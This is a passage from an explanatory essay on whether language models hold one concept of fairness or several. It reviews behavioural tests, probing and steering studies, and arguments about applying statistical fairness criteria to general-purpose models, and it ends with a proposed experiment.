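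Bhargava and colleagues subtracted the share of equal verdicts on the "likely" question from the share on the "should" question. The average difference ranged from +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to −0.14 for GPT-5.5. Some of the "should" prompts, but none of the "likely" prompts, included an instruction to select one candidate. This instruction accounted for part of GPT-5.5's result, which was +0.02 without it. In a simplified prompt, removing single words shifted a model's average by up to 0.46, which was enough to change the ranking of the models but never the sign of an average.

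When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. The order of two names is irrelevant under any account of fairness, so something other than a concept of fairness decided many of these answers. Presentation also affects people's judgements. Van Berkel and colleagues found that people's fairness ratings changed with the type of chart they were shown.

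These cases can't distinguish between the statistical criteria, because the candidates are identical and the comparison doesn't include anyone's later performance. Bhargava and colleagues chose equal treatment as their standard, but acknowledged that some people think the fair choice in a tie is the disadvantaged candidate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, studied cases in which treating groups differently might be fair. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among university teachers, and another is the same but about sewing machine operators. The expected answer for teachers is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that job, and for operators it is neither. They used four sets of 2,000 questions, and the expected answer was different treatment for half of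 each set and equal treatment for the other half.

Zhang and colleagues had ten models first state which principle applied and then answer the question. In every set, the expected answer was different treatment for half of the questions. GPT-5.6 Luna chose different treatment for 97% of the questions about jobs but only 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Kimi K2.6 chose it for 99% of the questions in one set and almost none in another. Such lopsided choices within a set suggest that the models were responding to the type of question more than to the facts of each case, although a single standard that depends on context could produce some variation between sets.

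The principle a model stated did not always affect its answer either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated principle with the expected one, and then with its opposite. In two of the four sets, this made little difference to how well the models answered. Asking a model which principle it follows may therefore reveal little about how it reaches its answers.

### Looking for fairness inside a model

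As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A small model may have 2,048 of them per layer, so each list can be treated as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. To look for a representation of fairness, a researcher records the activations for texts about fairness and for comparison texts. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple program that learns a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high for the fairness texts and low for the others. These weights define a direction in the space. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text concerns fairness.

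Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Line of Sight* (2025) notes that probes often find features that have no effect on a model's output, and recommends steering as a further test. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its answers change. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a simple version that gets the direction without a probe, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. For example, adding this difference pushes the model towards loyalty, and subtracting it pushes the model towards betrayal.

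Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for each concern by averaging the activations for about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting ones. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In models trained only to predict text, posts about a concern tended to score higher along its direction than comparison posts did, but the separation was sometimes weak. The most that can be said for every model and concern is that the post about the concern scored higher in more than 55% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

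Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily as the steering got stronger. So these models have a direction for fairness that affects their answers.

But the method averages the fairness scenarios, so it would find a single direction even if half of them were about equal shares and half were about rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute. Yu and colleagues mention in a footnote that recent versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. A researcher could compute a direction for each and test whether pushing along one also changes answers about the other.

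Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many narrower features without being told which concepts to look for. In one model, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. That split does not show that "care" is ambiguous, and several features for fairness would not by themselves show that "fair" has several meanings.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how much the directions for different moral concerns overlap in small open models, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles). In the main model, fairness had a cosine of 0.29 with loyalty and with authority, 0.26 with care and 0.20 with sanctity. The average for all pairs of moral concerns was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts such as tense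 and topic. Fairness is therefore distinct from the other concerns but has something in common with them. The common part might be emotional tone, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, and each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences.

Finding two directions for fairness would also not prove that a model has two concepts of it, because one distinction can produce several directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks for the direction that distinguishes cases where a model followed its user from cases where it followed its operator's standing instructions. Three common methods all separated the two kinds of case, but the directions they found were nearly unrelated, with average cosines of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

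Zhang and colleagues came closest to finding a split between equal and different treatment. They gave seven open models the same scenario, first with a label for equal treatment and then with one for different treatment, and recorded which neurons (units that produce some of a model's activations) changed most. Switching off the neurons associated with equal treatment reduced correct answers by 35% on average in cases that called for it, and switching off those associated with different treatment reduced them by 17% in the other cases. Switching off the same number of neurons at random reduced correct answers much less.

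However, the two versions of each scenario differed only in their label, "Liberty" or "Difference". This method would probably find two sets of neurons for any two instructions that a model can follow. A judge with a single concept of fairness could follow either instruction, so the result doesn't show that these models have two concepts of fairness.

None of these studies looked for separate representations of calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity. A probe is trained to detect the distinction its labels mark, and no one has trained one on labels that distinguish these criteria.

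### Whether the criteria apply to general-purpose models

The statistical criteria may not apply to much of what language models do. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) give several arguments that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model satisfies even one of the standard criteria in all its uses. The impossibility theorems, by contrast, concern conflicts between criteria.

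The rule that a model should not have access to sensitive attributes such as sex or nationality is hard to apply to language models. A bank can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but a language model learns from ordinary text, where such information appears throughout. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time traveling in South America because she grew up in Portugal. Removing "Portugal" would also remove the clue that she was probably in Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also infer a writer's age, sex and location from the text.

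Criteria that compare groups also need a definite population. Suppose a program flags everyone with a prior arrest. It satisfies demographic parity in a city where half of each group has been arrested, but not in a city where half of one group and a quarter of the other have been. A general-purpose model has users everywhere, so no single population is the right one to test. The information it should ignore also varies from task to task. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor often needs to know a patient's sex.

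Combining programs that are each fair can also produce an unfair result. Suppose two screening programs each pass 50 of the 100 people in each of two groups, so each program satisfies demographic parity. In the first group, both programs pass the same 50 people, but in the second, only 25 people pass both. If a developer requires people to pass both programs, 50% of the first group will pass but only 25% of the second.

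Anthis and colleagues also discuss fairness to the websites a model learns from. A search engine might be fair if it gives equally relevant sites equal exposure. A model that explains how to roast coffee without mentioning any site also gives them equal exposure, because none of them gets any, but their owners could still complain that the model's developer profited from their work.

These arguments give convincing reasons to doubt a guarantee that covers every use, but they don't show that a particular use can't be fair. If a bank has a language model score loan applicants, the theorems apply as they would to any other predictor, because there are scores, outcomes and groups. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific settings, and they acknowledge that their case isn't mathematical and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. But they go too far in claiming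 that several group criteria cannot hold together in real settings even approximately. As the table of five-point tolerances showed, a good enough predictor can come close to meeting them together.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion about models that create people in pictures or stories. The statistical criteria can't determine which mix of people the model should produce, because nobody makes decisions about invented people and they have no real outcomes, such as repaying a loan or defaulting. The paper treats this as a limit on where the criteria apply, not as a defect in them.

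*FairLens* (2026) tests models that interpret images in healthcare, hiring and legal cases. Differences between groups in the rate of adverse outcomes averaged only 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. But in healthcare, the models gave people a role or status that the evidence didn't support in 46% of cases on average. Whether a difference between groups looks small also depends on how it is measured. One model's adverse-outcome rates were 0.1% for Asian people and 0.9% for Black people, which is a difference of 0.8 percentage points but a ninefold ratio.

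If a chatbot writes a warmer reference for a man than for an equally qualified woman, people will call that unfair, even though the chatbot hasn't predicted anything. The statistical criteria therefore can't fully define "fair" as people ordinarily use it. At most, they describe what fairness requires of predictions. Hedden could accept this, because his claim about calibration concerns only predictions. Someone who thinks each criterion is one meaning of "fair" would find this harder to accept, because the word would need another meaning to cover the reference.

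### An experiment that would separate the criteria

Asking a model whether COMPAS was fair would be a poor test of whether it has two concepts of fairness. Its training text probably includes ProPublica's articles, Northpointe's reply and the philosophers' arguments, so it might just summarise the debate, which doesn't require having both concepts. Researchers could reduce this problem by using new cases with new numbers. Better still, they could train a model on text without discussions of fair prediction.

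The three new cases from the earlier training example would be a good starting point, because each satisfies only one of sufficiency, equalized odds and demographic parity. Researchers could present each case as a decision about bail, loans or scholarships, in several languages and with the groups in either order, and ask whether the predictor is fair without naming a criterion. They would also need to check that the model can calculate the relevant rates, or they might mistake poor arithmetic for a moral view, as in the division problems. As a control, they could use the same numbers to describe rain in two towns, since a feature that responds equally to towns and defendants is tracking arithmetic rather than fairness.

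Next, they would train a probe on the model's verdicts about bail and test it on loans. They would also use the same method to compute a separate direction for each criterion, and measure how closely these directions match. For a baseline, they would compare two directions for the same criterion, each computed from a different half of the cases. Even for a single moral concern, when Reblitz-Richardson retrained probes on resampled examples, they typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original.

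Researchers would then steer the model along each direction to test whether it affects the model's verdicts. If the model has one meaning of "fair", steering along any of the directions should change its verdicts on all three cases together. If it has several, steering along the calibration direction should make it more likely to call calibrated predictors fair, but have little effect on its verdicts about predictors that only have equal error rates. If the indicator reading is right, verdicts should change when researchers alter the model's representation of why the base rates differ, or of how being flagged affects a person, even if the numbers stay the same.

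If a push made the model approve of everything, the result would look like evidence for a single concept of fairness. So the researchers should also ask the model whether each predictor is accurate, legal and cheap, and check that the push doesn't change those answers. Two directions might also merely represent the two camps of writers described earlier. To test this, the researchers could have the model answer once as a test designer and once as a public defender, and see whether changing the speaker explains all the movement along the directions.
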